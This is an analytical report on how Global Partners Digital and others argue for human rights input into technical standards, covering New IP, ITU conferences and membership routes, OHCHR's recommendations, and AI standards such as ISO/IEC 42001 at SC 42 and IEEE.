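# Global Partners Digital and human rights in AI technical standards

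## Why Global Partners Digital says technical standards need human rights input

Global Partners Digital (GPD) is a London organisation that works on human rights and digital policy. It described itself as a "social purpose company" in *Global Digital Compact* (2023), its submission to the UN talks on an agreement of that name, and as "a human rights organisation" in a submission to another UN consultation (Global Partners Digital, 2025). Both times it stated much the same aim, that human rights should underpin the digital environment. It pursues that aim through advocacy, training, research and networks of civil society organisations (CSOs), the non-governmental and non-commercial groups that work on rights or consumer protection.

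Global Partners Digital (GPD) works on technical standards because it treats the bodies that write them as policymaking forums. On its information page about the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, GPD says that helping civil society organisations take part in such bodies is part of its mission.

### How a voluntary document becomes hard to avoid

A technical standard is an agreed specification for doing something in a repeatable way. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and JPEG are familiar ones. Standards bodies usually adopt them by consensus, and following them is usually voluntary. The bodies that matter most here are these:

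| Body | What it does |
|---|---|
| ITU | UN agency in which only states vote; its standards sector, ITU-T, writes standards called Recommendations |
| WTSA | The ITU conference that sets ITU-T's work programme every four years |
| ISO | Writes international standards for most industries; has one member body per country |
| IEC | Does the same for electrical and electronic technology |
| SC 42 | The joint ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI standards |
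| IEEE | An engineers' professional association that also writes standards |
| CEN and CENELEC | Write European standards, CENELEC for electrical technology and CEN for most other fields |
| JTC 21 | The joint CEN and CENELEC committee for AI standards |
| ETSI | Writes European telecommunications standards |
| IETF | An open community that maintains the internet's main protocols |

Compatibility is a major reason companies follow technical standards. A phone maker may leave out Wi-Fi, but few people will buy the phone. Governments also commonly draw on standards when they write national law and policy, including the more than 4,000 Recommendations produced by ITU-T, none of which is binding (Wingfield, 2022, *The ITU*, on GPD's website). Some laws make a standard compulsory, especially for safety. Others, such as the EU's AI Act, accept conformity with a standard as evidence of compliance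 with the law. Public buyers can achieve a similar result by naming a standard in a tender.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells states to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. A regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Caeiro, Jones and Taylor pointed out in *Technical Standards and Human Rights* that the agreement does not list threats to human rights among the reasons for departing from a standard. The list is open-ended, though, so a state could still attempt a human rights defence, but it might not succeed. The presumption covers standards from ISO and IEC as well as the ITU, so it applies to international AI standards too.

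### GPD's argument

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, GPD's case runs like this:

1. Design choices in a standard can make rights easier to exercise or easier to violate.
2. Standards bodies mostly lack human rights expertise, and the people whom their standards affect are mostly absent.
3. Human rights specialists and CSOs should therefore take part in writing standards.

The claim about design is the best supported. Global Partners Digital's *Navigating Human Rights in the Digital Environment*, a 2024 guide to the WTSA, says that standards can "either facilitate or hinder" free expression, association, peaceful assembly and privacy, depending on their design and implementation. *Human rights and technical standard-setting processes for new and emerging digital technologies* (2023), by the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), gives supporting examples from the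 history of the internet. The original web protocol, HTTP, had no built-in encryption, which helped mass surveillance programmes to emerge. Its encrypted version, HTTPS, later closed much of the gap. In 2015 the IETF added an error code, 451, that tells users when a page is unavailable for legal reasons, which makes censorship easier to see and challenge. Standards still do not settle how people will use a technology. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, wrote in its own submission to OHCHR that standards are "not completely determinative", but that they are critical to what is possible.

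GPD wrote in the same guide that the ITU is largely inaccessible to the people its decisions would affect most. OHCHR's figures, given below, broadly support this point for other bodies as well.

The conclusion also depends on participation changing the result, and GPD offers less evidence for this. Its *Three reasons human rights defenders should care about the ITU* (2022) credits joint civil society work at the ITU's 2018 governing conference with "some important successes", but that conference sets the ITU's mandate and does not draft standards. WITNESS, a group that supports people who use video to defend human rights, provides a closer example. It joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, made up mainly of technology and news companies, which writes a standard for recording where a piece of media came from. WITNESS's *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards*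 includes the need for comprehensive harm assessments among its lessons, and OHCHR has held up the coalition's own assessment as an example for other standards bodies. This is evidence that the process changed, but it does not show whether the standard does less harm as a result.

GPD made this argument to states in two submissions on the Global Digital Compact. In April 2023, it asked them not to steer technical protocols and standards in ways that impede the free flow of information or fail to respect human rights. Global Partners Digital's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024) comments on the text line by line. One draft clause committed states to develop open-source software, platforms and standards through "multistakeholder cooperation". GPD wanted "a multistakeholder approach" instead, because it feared that governments could read "cooperation" more narrowly.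 Under the narrower reading, other stakeholders would be consulted but would not share in decisions.

### A worked example: New IP

GPD's main example is New IP, a set of Chinese proposals to replace the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules for sending data across the internet. According to Caeiro and her co-authors, Huawei first presented the idea at the ITU in 2018 as "Decentralized Internet Infrastructure" and brought it back in 2019 as New IP. In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese telecoms operators and a Chinese ministry asked ITU-T to begin designing a new protocol system, according to Sharp's (2020) paper for the Internet Society, *An analysis of the "New IP" proposal to the ITU-T*.

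At present a device cuts data into packets of about 1,500 bytes. Each packet has a payload and a header, and the header holds just enough information for routers to pass the packet on. Durand (2021), in *New IP*, a presentation by a technologist at ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names, summed up the proposal as IP with larger headers. He then traced what would follow:

1. The header carries a contract that guarantees a certain bandwidth and delay, and routers treat each flow of data accordingly.
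2. Reserved bandwidth is expensive, so somebody has to pay for it, which calls for a charging scheme that reaches down to the individual user.
3. Charging the right person requires every router to authenticate every packet.
4. Loss of privacy then becomes a feature of the network itself.

Other parts of the design supported the same conclusion. Sharp described a flexible address format that could hold identifiers for devices, content and people. The final version of the chapter by Caeiro and her co-authors, published by Chatham House (2022), also described a "shut off" protocol that would let the network discard packets or disconnect a device, and permanent identifiers combined with blockchain records.

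Such a network puts several rights at risk. Collecting someone's browsing history interferes with their privacy even if nobody looks at the record. Free expression suffers when people censor themselves because they know they are traceable, or when an operator blocks them. A government could also prevent a protest by cutting off only its organisers, which would be less noticeable than shutting down the whole network. The same tracking would let a state single out a minority.

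It is hard to know how much of this would have happened. Durand noted that New IP had no standards and no public reference implementation, so the harms are inferences from slides and proposals. The Internet Governance Project (2020) thought that Huawei's involvement guaranteed a politicised debate, and was sceptical of claims that Chinese standards export Communist Party control. Some of the critics also had a stake in the outcome, because ICANN and the Internet Society, which hosts the IETF, both belong to the system that New IP would have displaced. GPD's account is not independent of the Chatham House one, because its guide takes its list of privacy harms from the paper by Caeiro and her co-authors, and Caeiro helped to review the guide.

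According to *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights*, by the Washington think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), industry representatives spotted the danger of New IP and alerted the US government, which joined European and other states in blocking it. Sharp objected largely on engineering grounds, arguing that New IP would duplicate existing work, cost a great deal and probably produce networks that could not interoperate. Although the episode is good evidence that a network design can threaten rights, it is rather weak evidence that human rights groups are needed to stop one. GPD's best answer is that the effort continued through attempts to standardise New IP's building blocks one at a time, which are easier to miss than a plan to replace the internet.

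### OHCHR's 2023 report

The UN Human Rights Council asked OHCHR to study the subject in 2021. OHCHR held an expert consultation in Geneva in February 2023, took written submissions and published its findings that year as document A/HRC/53/42. GPD does not appear to have made its own submission, but it helped organise a session at the UN's Internet Governance Forum that October, recorded in IGF's *Internet standards and human rights* (2023), on how to put the recommendations into practice.

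OHCHR concluded that human rights often play only a minor role in standard-setting. Most standards bodies had made no clear commitment to human rights and had no human rights staff working on standards. Human rights impact assessments were rare, and nobody systematically monitored the effects of a standard after its adoption. Some participants resisted change because they considered standards non-political, while others expected delay and higher costs.

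Participation in standards bodies is lopsided. At the IETF, which anyone may join, 38.9 per cent of meeting participants came from the United States and 9.7 per cent from China, according to data presented in 2021. By one estimate, women made up 15 per cent of participants at the IETF; in ITU-T's study groups, they made up 27 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Full membership of ITU-T cost a large company 31,800 Swiss francs a year. Smaller members paid less, but travel to meetings could take up many weeks a year. States could also object to the membership of particular groups.

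OHCHR's recommendations fall to four sets of actors:

- **States** should oppose standards that could foreseeably facilitate human rights violations, put human rights experts in their delegations and support civil society's participation. When they hand regulatory work to a standards body, they keep their own legal obligations.
- **Standards bodies** should commit themselves to human rights, screen new projects for high risks, assess and monitor impacts, publish their working documents without charge and reduce or waive fees.
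- **Companies** should carry out human rights due diligence on the standards they propose or support.
- **Civil society** should build its technical capacity and share information about upcoming work.

These recommendations are not binding, but one group of governments, the Freedom Online Coalition, has echoed them to some extent. Its *Joint Statement on Technical Standards and Human Rights in Digital Technologies* (2024) reminded states that their human rights obligations also apply in standards bodies.

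### ITIF's objection

ITIF told the same inquiry that "standards are not central to the issue". It argued that governments impose their values on technology through laws, so human rights advocates should take their concerns to legislators. It also argued that standards are voluntary, so if the ITU adopted a facial recognition standard built for ethnic profiling, other countries could refuse to use it. ITIF held that the troubling proposals are concentrated at the ITU because governments control it, while the openness and consensus rules of bodies such as the IETF, ISO and IEEE filter out bad ideas. It expected human rights experts to have no influence without technical proficiency.

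Much of this is right, and GPD would agree with a good part of it. It also wants work on internet protocols to stay with the IETF and away from the ITU. But the fact that standards are voluntary doesn't fully support ITIF's argument. The United States can easily decline a standard, but this is harder for a small regulator that has few engineers and copies ITU texts because it cannot write its own. Trade rules push such a regulator further towards adoption.

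HTTP is a counterexample to the claim that open bodies are safe. Its lack of encryption exposed people's traffic on a huge scale, even though nobody designed it that way for authoritarian ends. ITIF can fairly reply that the IETF declared pervasive monitoring an attack in 2014 and set out to design against it, but that correction came after the harm. Openness also helps only if human rights advocates take part. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights group, joined the World Wide Web Consortium in 1997 and attended its first IETF meeting in 2001. CDT (2023) called genuinely multistakeholder bodies a key place to bring in human rights, which seems a reason to participate in them. ITIF itself recommended that governments have human rights experts on hand for work at the ITU, ISO and IEC.

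### From network protocols to AI

New IP would have changed something every internet user depends on, but AI standards mostly work differently. They tend to cover how an organisation manages risk, handles data and tests its systems, and two companies can follow the same standard and release very different products. A developer who ignores a risk management standard can still connect to everyone else, so the need for compatibility puts far less pressure on developers to follow it than to follow a protocol.

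The pressure can come from law instead. OHCHR was uneasy about laws, such as the draft EU AI Act, that leave standards bodies to fill in the requirements, because decisions that affect rights may then pass from public authorities to committees. ITIF's advice to take human rights concerns to legislators is less useful when legislators have left the details to a standard.

The rights questions in New IP concerned the packet header, while those in an AI testing standard concern judgements about which harms count, whose data the test must include and what error rate is good enough. A face recognition system can have a low average error and still fail badly for one ethnic group, and it would pass a standard that required only a low average error. Engineers can measure the gap, but how large a gap people should have to accept is not an engineering question. On this point, the case for outside expertise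 is, if anything, stronger for AI than for protocols. But the link between standard and outcome is weaker for AI, since a company can follow every step of a process and still build something harmful.

An AI standard can affect human rights through the technical features it requires. In 2019 Chinese companies proposed a facial recognition standard at the ITU that, according to ITIF, required systems to store features including race and skin colour. A system built to that specification would have been suitable for ethnic profiling.

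The evidence on who takes part applies less directly to AI standards. OHCHR's numbers come mainly from the IETF, the World Wide Web Consortium and the ITU. A joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC writes the international AI standards. OHCHR described one barrier to taking part in ISO and IEC, which is that both organizations allow only one member body per country, but it gave no comparable count of their participants.

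GPD connected AI with technical standards gradually. Its April 2023 submission treated AI as a matter for regulation, through legal duties, redress and prohibitions, and mentioned technical standards only under internet fragmentation. A year later, it argued that the coordination of "human rights-based normative and technical standards" must come before any global fund to spread access to AI. It also asked states to prohibit some systems, including social scoring and the use of biometrics to infer emotions, for which no testing standard would be good enough. The report of the October 2023 session called AI a chance to include civil society from the beginning, but added that AI's particular challenges "may require a different approach", which it did not specify.

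## The International Telecommunication Union: GPD's guides and its position on AI

GPD's most detailed guidance on standards concerns the ITU. In October 2017, GPD opened an online hub for groups preparing for the ITU's 2018 Plenipotentiary Conference, where states set the agency's direction. Over the following year, it added short explainers on development, the Internet of Things, cybersecurity and radio spectrum, an events calendar, and a series on how different regions prepare their positions. The hub's log of updates, which runs to February 2020, lists no explainer on AI.

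Many civil society organisations told GPD that they found the ITU's structure hard to follow, so Wingfield helped write an explainer in September 2022. GPD's July 2024 guide to the WTSA takes organisations through that single conference and sets out GPD's position on AI at the ITU. GPD's current web page on the agency is a short summary that points readers to the next Plenipotentiary, in Doha in November 2026.

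### Who decides

States founded the ITU in 1865 to make sending telegrams between countries as easy as sending them within one. As new media arrived, from the telephone to the satellite, states widened the ITU's remit instead of setting up new bodies. Extending it to the internet was more contentious. In 2012, according to Wingfield, 55 of the 144 delegations with voting rights did not sign a revised telecommunications treaty. Many states feared that a resolution attached to the treaty could take the ITU into internet governance.

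The Plenipotentiary is the ITU's highest body. Every four years it elects the agency's leaders, adopts its strategic and financial plans, and passes resolutions that guide all its work. Below it, the WTSA revises the resolutions that define ITU-T's programme and decides how many study groups there will be. The study groups, each covering a field such as security or future networks, turn that programme into research questions and write the Recommendations. A sentence on AI that diplomats agree at the Plenipotentiary can therefore justify years of drafting in the study groups.

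Only member states can vote at these conferences, and each has one vote. In Doha, they re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General with 164 of the 173 votes cast, Pham reports in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*. Companies and CSOs can pay to take part in a sector's work as Sector Members. At a Plenipotentiary, Sector Members are observers and have few chances to speak in the main meetings, though they can join ad hoc meetings and lobby delegations, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026).

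GPD's point that only states decide is accurate for the conferences that set the mandate, but too simple for the study groups that draft Recommendations. ITU's *Membership categories*, a table of participation rights, gives Sector Members a part in "final decision-making" on standards.

GPD does not describe the ITU consistently. *International Telecommunication Union*, its current page on the agency, labels the ITU "multistakeholder" and "partly open", but the page's text calls it a multilateral process in which only states have decision-making power. The page's key defines "multistakeholder" as giving non-governmental stakeholders a formal role, which the ITU's paying members do have. That is a generous test, and GPD's comments on the Global Digital Compact applied a stricter one, that non-governmental stakeholders should share in decisions. The inconsistency matters because GPD's case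 against AI work at the ITU depends on the agency being multilateral.

### The 2024 guide as a procedure

Global Partners Digital recommended joining a national delegation as the most effective way into the WTSA. A CSO starts by finding out which government agency leads on standards, who heads the delegation and what rules its members must follow. It then has to earn the officials' trust. Some governments that favour wider participation may also take on a human rights expert from another country. A CSO can instead become a Sector Member or an Associate. Associate membership is cheaper but limited to one study group.

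| Route | Yearly fee, Swiss francs | Time | Freedom to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| National delegation | None | Building trust, then usually three or four national meetings as well as regional ones | Must support the state's position; only the head of delegation can authorise a speech on its behalf |
| ITU-T Sector Member | 31,800, or 3,975 for eligible organisations in the poorest countries | State approval, then study group meetings, mostly in Geneva | Can put its own view; no vote at conferences |
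| ITU-T Associate | 10,600, or 3,975 for a small enterprise (1,987.50 in a developing country) | State approval, then one study group | Can put its own view in that group; no seat at the WTSA |

The fees are from the ITU's current price list, and new members pay a year in advance. Travel costs extra for every route, although some governments pay for their delegates. Universities get better terms than CSOs. They can join all three sectors and attend the WTSA for 3,975 francs, or half that in a developing country, so a CSO may be able to take part more cheaply through a willing university partner.

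Every route gives a CSO a TIES account, the login it needs to read the ITU working documents it is trying to influence. A government can limit its delegates' accounts to WTSA papers, and Associates can see only their own study group's working documents.

Much of the negotiation happens before the assembly opens. Governments begin preparing about a year and a half ahead for meetings of seven regional organisations, such as the African Telecommunications Union, where they agree common proposals. GPD thought civil society had a better chance of stopping a bad proposal at this stage. Its own guide came late for that, because by July 2024 the regional work was almost over and the remaining meetings ran only from 23 July to early September. Groups preparing for the next assembly, in 2028, can make better use of the advice.

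States had to submit their proposals by 16 September 2024, about four weeks before the assembly. GPD told CSOs to compare each proposal with earlier versions of the resolution and to concentrate on the part that instructs ITU bodies to act. It listed three kinds of change to look for: a bigger ITU-T role in running the internet, mandatory standards for the internet's building blocks, and language that plays down multistakeholder governance. Because all three concern who makes decisions, a reader who used only this list could miss a proposal that stayed within the ITU's remit but harmed privacy.

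The assembly lasts two weeks. In the first, delegates edit texts resolution by resolution and states adopt the easy ones as they go. Delegates also hold bilateral and informal meetings that are not on the official calendar, and a CSO learns of these only through its delegation. Most of the bargaining happens in the second week, and delegates should have settled the changes by the middle of that week. If talks on an existing resolution break down, its text will most likely stay the same.

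That default helps some of GPD's aims and hurts others. A CSO that wants to keep the ITU out of a field may need only a few determined states to hold out, but adding a human rights safeguard requires nearly everyone to agree. The guide recommended both kinds of advocacy without pointing out how much harder the second would be.

### A small group chooses a route

An imaginary digital rights group has six staff and is based in a country where income per head is below 2,000 US dollars. It is worried about work by ITU-T's security study group on identity management for AI agents (software that carries out tasks on someone's behalf). A poor design could tie everything an agent does to a named person.

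GPD advised groups with a single topic to become Associates because it costs much less than Sector membership. For this group, however, Sector membership may be cheaper, at a reduced rate of 3,975 francs a year compared with the ordinary Associate fee of 10,600. Associate membership is cheaper only if the group's government certifies it as a small enterprise, which lowers the fee to 1,987.50 francs. For that lower fee, ITU's *Terms & Conditions* also require fewer than 250 employees and annual revenue below 15 million francs, which a group with a staff of six would easily meet. Over four years, Sector membership would cost 15,900 francs and Associate membership at the lower fee would cost 7,950, but flights to Geneva could easily cost more than the difference.

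If the government shares the group's concern, the sensible plan is to buy the cheaper membership now, comment on the drafts, and use the credibility gained to get onto the 2028 delegation. Waiting for the assembly would be a mistake because the study group will have written much of the standard by then.

If the government wants traceable agents, joining its delegation would oblige the group to support them. The group would need the same government's approval to become an independent member, because the ITU does not process applications that a state has not approved, according to ITU's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. The group could still ask to join the delegation of another country or an existing Sector Member.

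International and regional organisations don't need a state's approval. They apply to the Secretary-General and, if they are non-profit, can ask the ITU to waive the fee. In return, they must let the ITU attend their meetings free of charge and see the documents. But the ITU's treaty limits this category to telecommunication, standardisation, financial and development organisations, so a human rights network would have to show that it qualifies. National groups in conflict with their own governments have the fewest ways to take part, although they may have the most to say about surveillance.

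### GPD's position on AI

At the 2020 WTSA, which the pandemic delayed until March 2022, states disagreed over whether ITU-T should have a mandate to develop AI standards. They rejected a proposed AI resolution but put its operative clauses in the meeting report. The report has less force than a resolution, but it could still encourage study groups to act. That autumn, the Plenipotentiary Conference in Bucharest adopted a separate AI resolution.

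In the cautiously worded *Resolution 214* (2022), states told the ITU to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies), including studies, information-sharing and capacity building. The resolution mentions standards only when describing other organisations' work. GPD feared that later versions would move ITU-T from studying and applying AI to standardising it, which GPD considered outside ITU-T's remit. It opposed this because only states can vote at the ITU, so the people most affected would be largely shut out, and because the work would duplicate that of open forums run by experts.

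The line between studying and standardising AI was already out of date. ITU Deputy Secretary-General Lamanauskas wrote in *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* that the agency had published 120 AI standards by March 2025 and had 130 more in development. Study groups can hardly have produced all of those in the few months after the October 2024 assembly. The Internet Society has since drawn a more workable line, supporting ITU studies on AI if they stay within the agency's technical remit and don't duplicate work elsewhere. A standard for using machine learning to balance traffic on a mobile network would easily meet those conditions, but a general standard for fairness in hiring software would not.

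The argument about duplication is also weaker for AI than for the internet. GPD could name the IETF and ICANN as open bodies for work on internet protocols and domain names, but it named no equivalent for AI. The main international alternative is the joint ISO and IEC committee, where participation is through national bodies, so moving work there would not automatically give civil society access.

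Opposing a wider remit for the ITU is consistent with wanting human rights in AI standards if the work moves to a body that CSOs can influence more easily. It is less consistent if the ITU continues the work anyway, because a resolution on AI standards could also include human rights safeguards, and a group trying to block the resolution is badly placed to improve it. A narrow remit also would not have dealt with the 2019 facial recognition proposal, which reached the ITU before it had any AI resolution. GPD's advice to follow the study groups is more useful against that kind of standard than its advice on the mandate.

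### The case for the ITU

The ITU's supporters can point out that each state has one vote, whatever it pays. States choose how many units to contribute to the budget. One unit is 318,000 francs a year, according to the ITU, so a state that contributes 40 units pays more than 12 million, while the least developed countries may pay a sixteenth of a unit, 19,875 francs. At the IETF's open meetings, by contrast, participants from the United States are by far the largest group. For a country with no large technology companies, a guaranteed vote can be worth more than the right to attend open meetings.

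Lamanauskas made a similar case about AI. He described extreme imbalances between countries in holding patents, releasing new tools and storing data, and argued that standards are essential if everyone is to benefit. He also said that standards development must reflect input from civil society, and that the ITU was working with OHCHR, ISO and IEC to bring human rights into the process.

This is a serious argument, and GPD did not really answer it in its guide. But a government does not necessarily vote as its people would, as the imaginary group above would find. Equal votes also do not give states fully equal influence. GPD noted that proposals from certain countries, including the United States and Brazil, carry particular weight in WTSA negotiations, and a small ministry cannot send an engineer to every study group. A rights group's strongest position may be to defend the equal vote while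 demanding better access, with lower fees and no government veto over membership.

### New Delhi and Doha

At WTSA-24, held in New Delhi in October 2024, states adopted Resolution 101, the kind of AI resolution they had rejected in 2022. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists it among the references for the agency's AI work. GPD had told CSOs to watch for new resolutions on AI and to counter any that expanded ITU-T's remit. Resolution 101 did not slow the AI work, but its adoption does not prove that the remit grew, since a resolution can also confine the work to telecommunications, as Resolution 214 did.

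By March 2026 the ITU counted more than 470 AI standards and related publications, published or in development. The 2025 figure covered only standards, so the two can't be used to calculate growth. Some of this work is plainly about telecommunications, such as tools for running 5G networks. Some goes beyond it, including a standard for embodied AI (systems such as robots) and the work on trust and identity for AI agents. The secretariat has asked for more money to keep up with the work.

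There is less evidence of progress toward GPD's aim of building human rights safeguards into ITU-T's work. The ITU helped lead the drafting of a joint statement on children's rights and AI, released in January 2026, but it is guidance, not a standard. The ITU's report describes the study groups' AI work in terms of toolkits, metrics and security threats, and mentions no human rights assessment of any draft.

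The Plenipotentiary in Doha ran from 9 to 27 November 2026. States and regional groups had submitted six proposals to amend Resolution 214. Five were modest, according to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID article by the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski. In the sixth, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and barring the ITU from work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics.

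The American proposal shows how GPD's aims can conflict. It would have limited the ITU's mandate, as GPD wanted, but it could also have left engineers with no mandate to discuss the ethics of the AI agents they were writing specifications for.

Governments instead agreed to expand the ITU's AI work, Arete News reported in *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026). Their priorities included AI standards for security and interoperability, and technical expertise in developing countries, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. At least on AI, this went against GPD's aim of keeping the ITU's mandate unchanged, though it addresses some of the case poorer states make for the ITU. There is no evidence that GPD's guidance influenced the results in Doha or New Delhi.

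The outcome for internet governance, GPD's older concern, is less clear. Before the conference, states disagreed over whether to reopen the telecommunications treaty that divided them in 2012, and some proposals dealt with the ITU's role in internet identifiers and the security of domain names. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how states settled these disputes. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, which contain the agreed texts. The ITU posted a provisional version on 27 November, but only authorised users can open it, so a CSO without a TIES account cannot check what its government agreed to.

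## International AI standards at ISO/IEC and IEEE: GPD's mapping, training and meetings

If governments had kept general AI standards out of the ITU, as GPD wanted, much of the work would have fallen to SC 42 and IEEE. Neither gives governments a vote as such. National standards bodies vote in SC 42, and while some are government agencies, others, such as Britain's BSI, are private organisations. Many IEEE working groups are made up of individuals. A CSO whose government would keep it out of the ITU may therefore still be able to take part in SC 42 or IEEE, although it will face other obstacles and find much less guidance from GPD.

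### How SC 42 writes a standard

ISO and IEC set up SC 42 in 2017. Under their joint rules, a standard usually goes through five steps:

1. A national body or partner organisation proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must name experts to work on it.
2. The experts write a draft in a working group. They act in a personal capacity, even though a national body nominated them.
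3. National bodies comment on a committee draft, and the working group answers the comments.
4. National bodies vote on a revised draft over twelve weeks. It passes if two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. ISO and IEC publish the standard, sometimes after a further vote, and review it at least every five years.

A civil society organisation gains most by joining early in a standard's development. Once members have agreed the scope, the working group can reject comments that fall outside it, and by the twelve-week vote most experts want to finish.

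CSOs usually take part in SC 42's work through a national body's "mirror committee", which decides how the country will vote and nominates its experts. Some national bodies charge committee members fees, but BSI is free to join and puts drafts online for public comment at the voting stage. A CSO has to persuade the companies on the committee before its comment can be submitted as the country's. However, someone from a CSO who is nominated as an expert has more freedom than a member of a national delegation at the ITU.

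An international organisation can instead apply for liaison status, which lets it receive drafts, send experts and submit comments, but not vote. The fullest kind of liaison is open only to non-profit organisations with members worldwide or across a broad region, and two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the application. A network of digital rights groups could qualify, but a single national group probably could not. According to ITU's *Comparative study* (2025), a review of how standards bodies handle human rights, civil society participation in ISO through liaisons "remains limited in practice". A group that only wants to follow the work can start with the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which covers SC 42 and the European committees.

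### How IEEE writes one

At IEEE, a committee sponsors a project and sets up a working group. In a group with individual membership, anyone interested can join and earn a vote by attending meetings. Other groups admit only organisations. When the draft is ready, a separate balloting group votes on it. Its members must belong to the IEEE Standards Association or pay a fee for the ballot. At least 75 per cent of them must return a ballot, and at least 75 per cent of the yes and no votes must be in favour. No single category of interest, such as producers or users, may make up more than a third of the balloting group.

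IEEE is formally the easiest to join of the bodies discussed so far, since a human rights specialist needs nobody's nomination. But a large company can pay several engineers to attend every call. ITU found that fees and the resources needed to take part often leave industry overrepresented at IEEE. The one-third rule limits this overrepresentation only at the ballot, after the working group has written the text.

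IEEE has also done more than SC 42 to make ethics a subject for standards. Its *Ethically Aligned Design* initiative, begun in 2016, led to the 7000 series, which covers topics such as algorithmic bias, transparency and privacy. The first in the series, IEEE 7000, gives engineers a process for identifying the values of people affected by a system and turning those values into design requirements.

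Companies can choose their ethical values, but human rights come from treaties that states have agreed to. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, CSOs, academics and investors, complained that standards often use words such as "ethics", "safety" or "trust" instead of referring to human rights (GNI (2025)). GPD had a similar worry about AI principles generally. It accepted ethical principles as a complement to human rights law, but thought they could weaken that law if governments and companies treated them as a substitute.

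### A worked example: ISO/IEC 42001

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. One requirement is a process for assessing how the organisation's AI systems could affect individuals, groups and societies. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying out such an assessment but sets no requirements.

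Imagine an employer that ranks job applicants with an AI system. The assessment shows that the system marks down people with career breaks, most of whom are women. If local discrimination law is weak, the employer could record the finding, judge the risk acceptable, keep the assessment private and still hold its certificate, provided it had followed its own procedures. A human rights expert could propose changes at several points:

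| What the standard requires | Possible change | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Assess consequences for people, taking account of the jurisdictions where the system operates | Assess them against internationally recognised human rights, whatever local law says | Too political, and laws differ |
| Document the result and decide which interested parties may see it | Consult the people affected and publish a summary | Cost and commercial secrecy |
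| Decide how to treat the risks | Do not deploy the system if a severe impact remains | A management standard sets procedures and does not set limits |

The first change is the most likely to be accepted, because the standard's guidance already lists human rights among the areas a company can consider. The expert would be asking SC 42 to move an existing idea into the requirements. This change would also address GNI's objection to AI standards that defer to "applicable legal requirements", which make people's protection depend on where they live. The third change would help the applicants most, but it would make this a different kind of standard.

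ISO's comment form has fields for the clause, the reason for the comment and the proposed new wording. A group that writes "this ignores women's rights" gives the editors little guidance on what to change, so the expert has to draft the replacement sentence. The next certain chance to change ISO/IEC 42001 is its five-year review, due by the end of 2028.

### GPD's hub, webinar and mapping

GPD does not appear to have published a guide to SC 42 or IEEE. Its AI hub contains its own research, a guide and calendar covering UN processes, and a long reading list for civil society. The reading list includes a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST and an Oxford Internet Institute report on standards in EU AI law, but nothing that explains to newcomers how to join a mirror committee.

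GPD's training is closer to what such a newcomer needs. Global Partners Digital's *AI, Human Rights and Engaging in Policymaking*, a webinar transcript published in January 2022, divides policymaking into scoping, process formation, drafting, agreement and adoption. The presenters named only the ITU as a source of technical standards, but the stages fit SC 42 quite well. Scoping corresponds to the proposal, process formation to the naming of experts, and agreement to the twelve-week vote. BSI puts the public draft online only at the voting stage, so a CSO that waits for it has missed the first three stages.

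They also advised CSOs to suit their arguments to the audience, for instance by stressing the economic side of an issue to a government that cares little about rights. This would be useful at ISO, where ITU found that technical experts tend to see human rights discussions as "too political". An engineer may reject a clause on discrimination but accept one on measuring error rates for each group of users. However, the committee might then keep the measurement without the reason for it, leaving nobody obliged to act on a bad result.

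Global Partners Digital (GPD) counted more than 50 active international AI initiatives for *Navigating the Global AI Governance Landscape* (2023). Nearly a quarter came from the UN system, and only two, the Council of Europe's AI treaty and the EU AI Act, aimed to set binding rules across borders. GPD found "limited avenues for meaningful stakeholder engagement" in most of the initiatives. Its article on the results mentions the ITU but not ISO, IEC or IEEE. A note says the last update was in February 2026, but the text still describes Britain's November 2023 AI Safety Summit as upcoming, so the count is best treated as a 2023 figure.

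GPD advised groups with little time to concentrate on binding initiatives with global reach. SC 42 would rank low by that test because its standards are voluntary. But GPD also warned against underestimating voluntary codes, which can fill the gap before regulators begin enforcing a law. That warning is the better guide to AI standards, especially where a law relies on them for its details.

### GPD and ECNL on standards at the UN

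GPD took up AI standards more directly with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a Dutch organisation that works on the legal conditions for civil society. In *AI Global Governance*, a draft study for the two organisations, Canales, McDonald and Barber (2024) assessed 17 bodies and mechanisms as possible models for governing AI, including the nuclear energy agency and the UN climate panel. They left out ISO and the IEEE Standards Association but acknowledged that adding them would be valuable.

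They argued that efforts to harmonise technical standards for AI should rest on international human rights law, and that a framework for managing AI risks contributes less to safety if it lacks a human rights benchmark. They also wanted civil society to help write such standards, with funding to make this possible.

Canales and colleagues also proposed tying any transfer of AI technology to adherence to standards on risk, much as the nuclear agency ties its help to compliance. This could protect people in countries that import AI, but it could also make poorer countries follow standards they had little part in writing, the problem GPD raises elsewhere. The proposal would be fair only if participation in standard-setting widened first.

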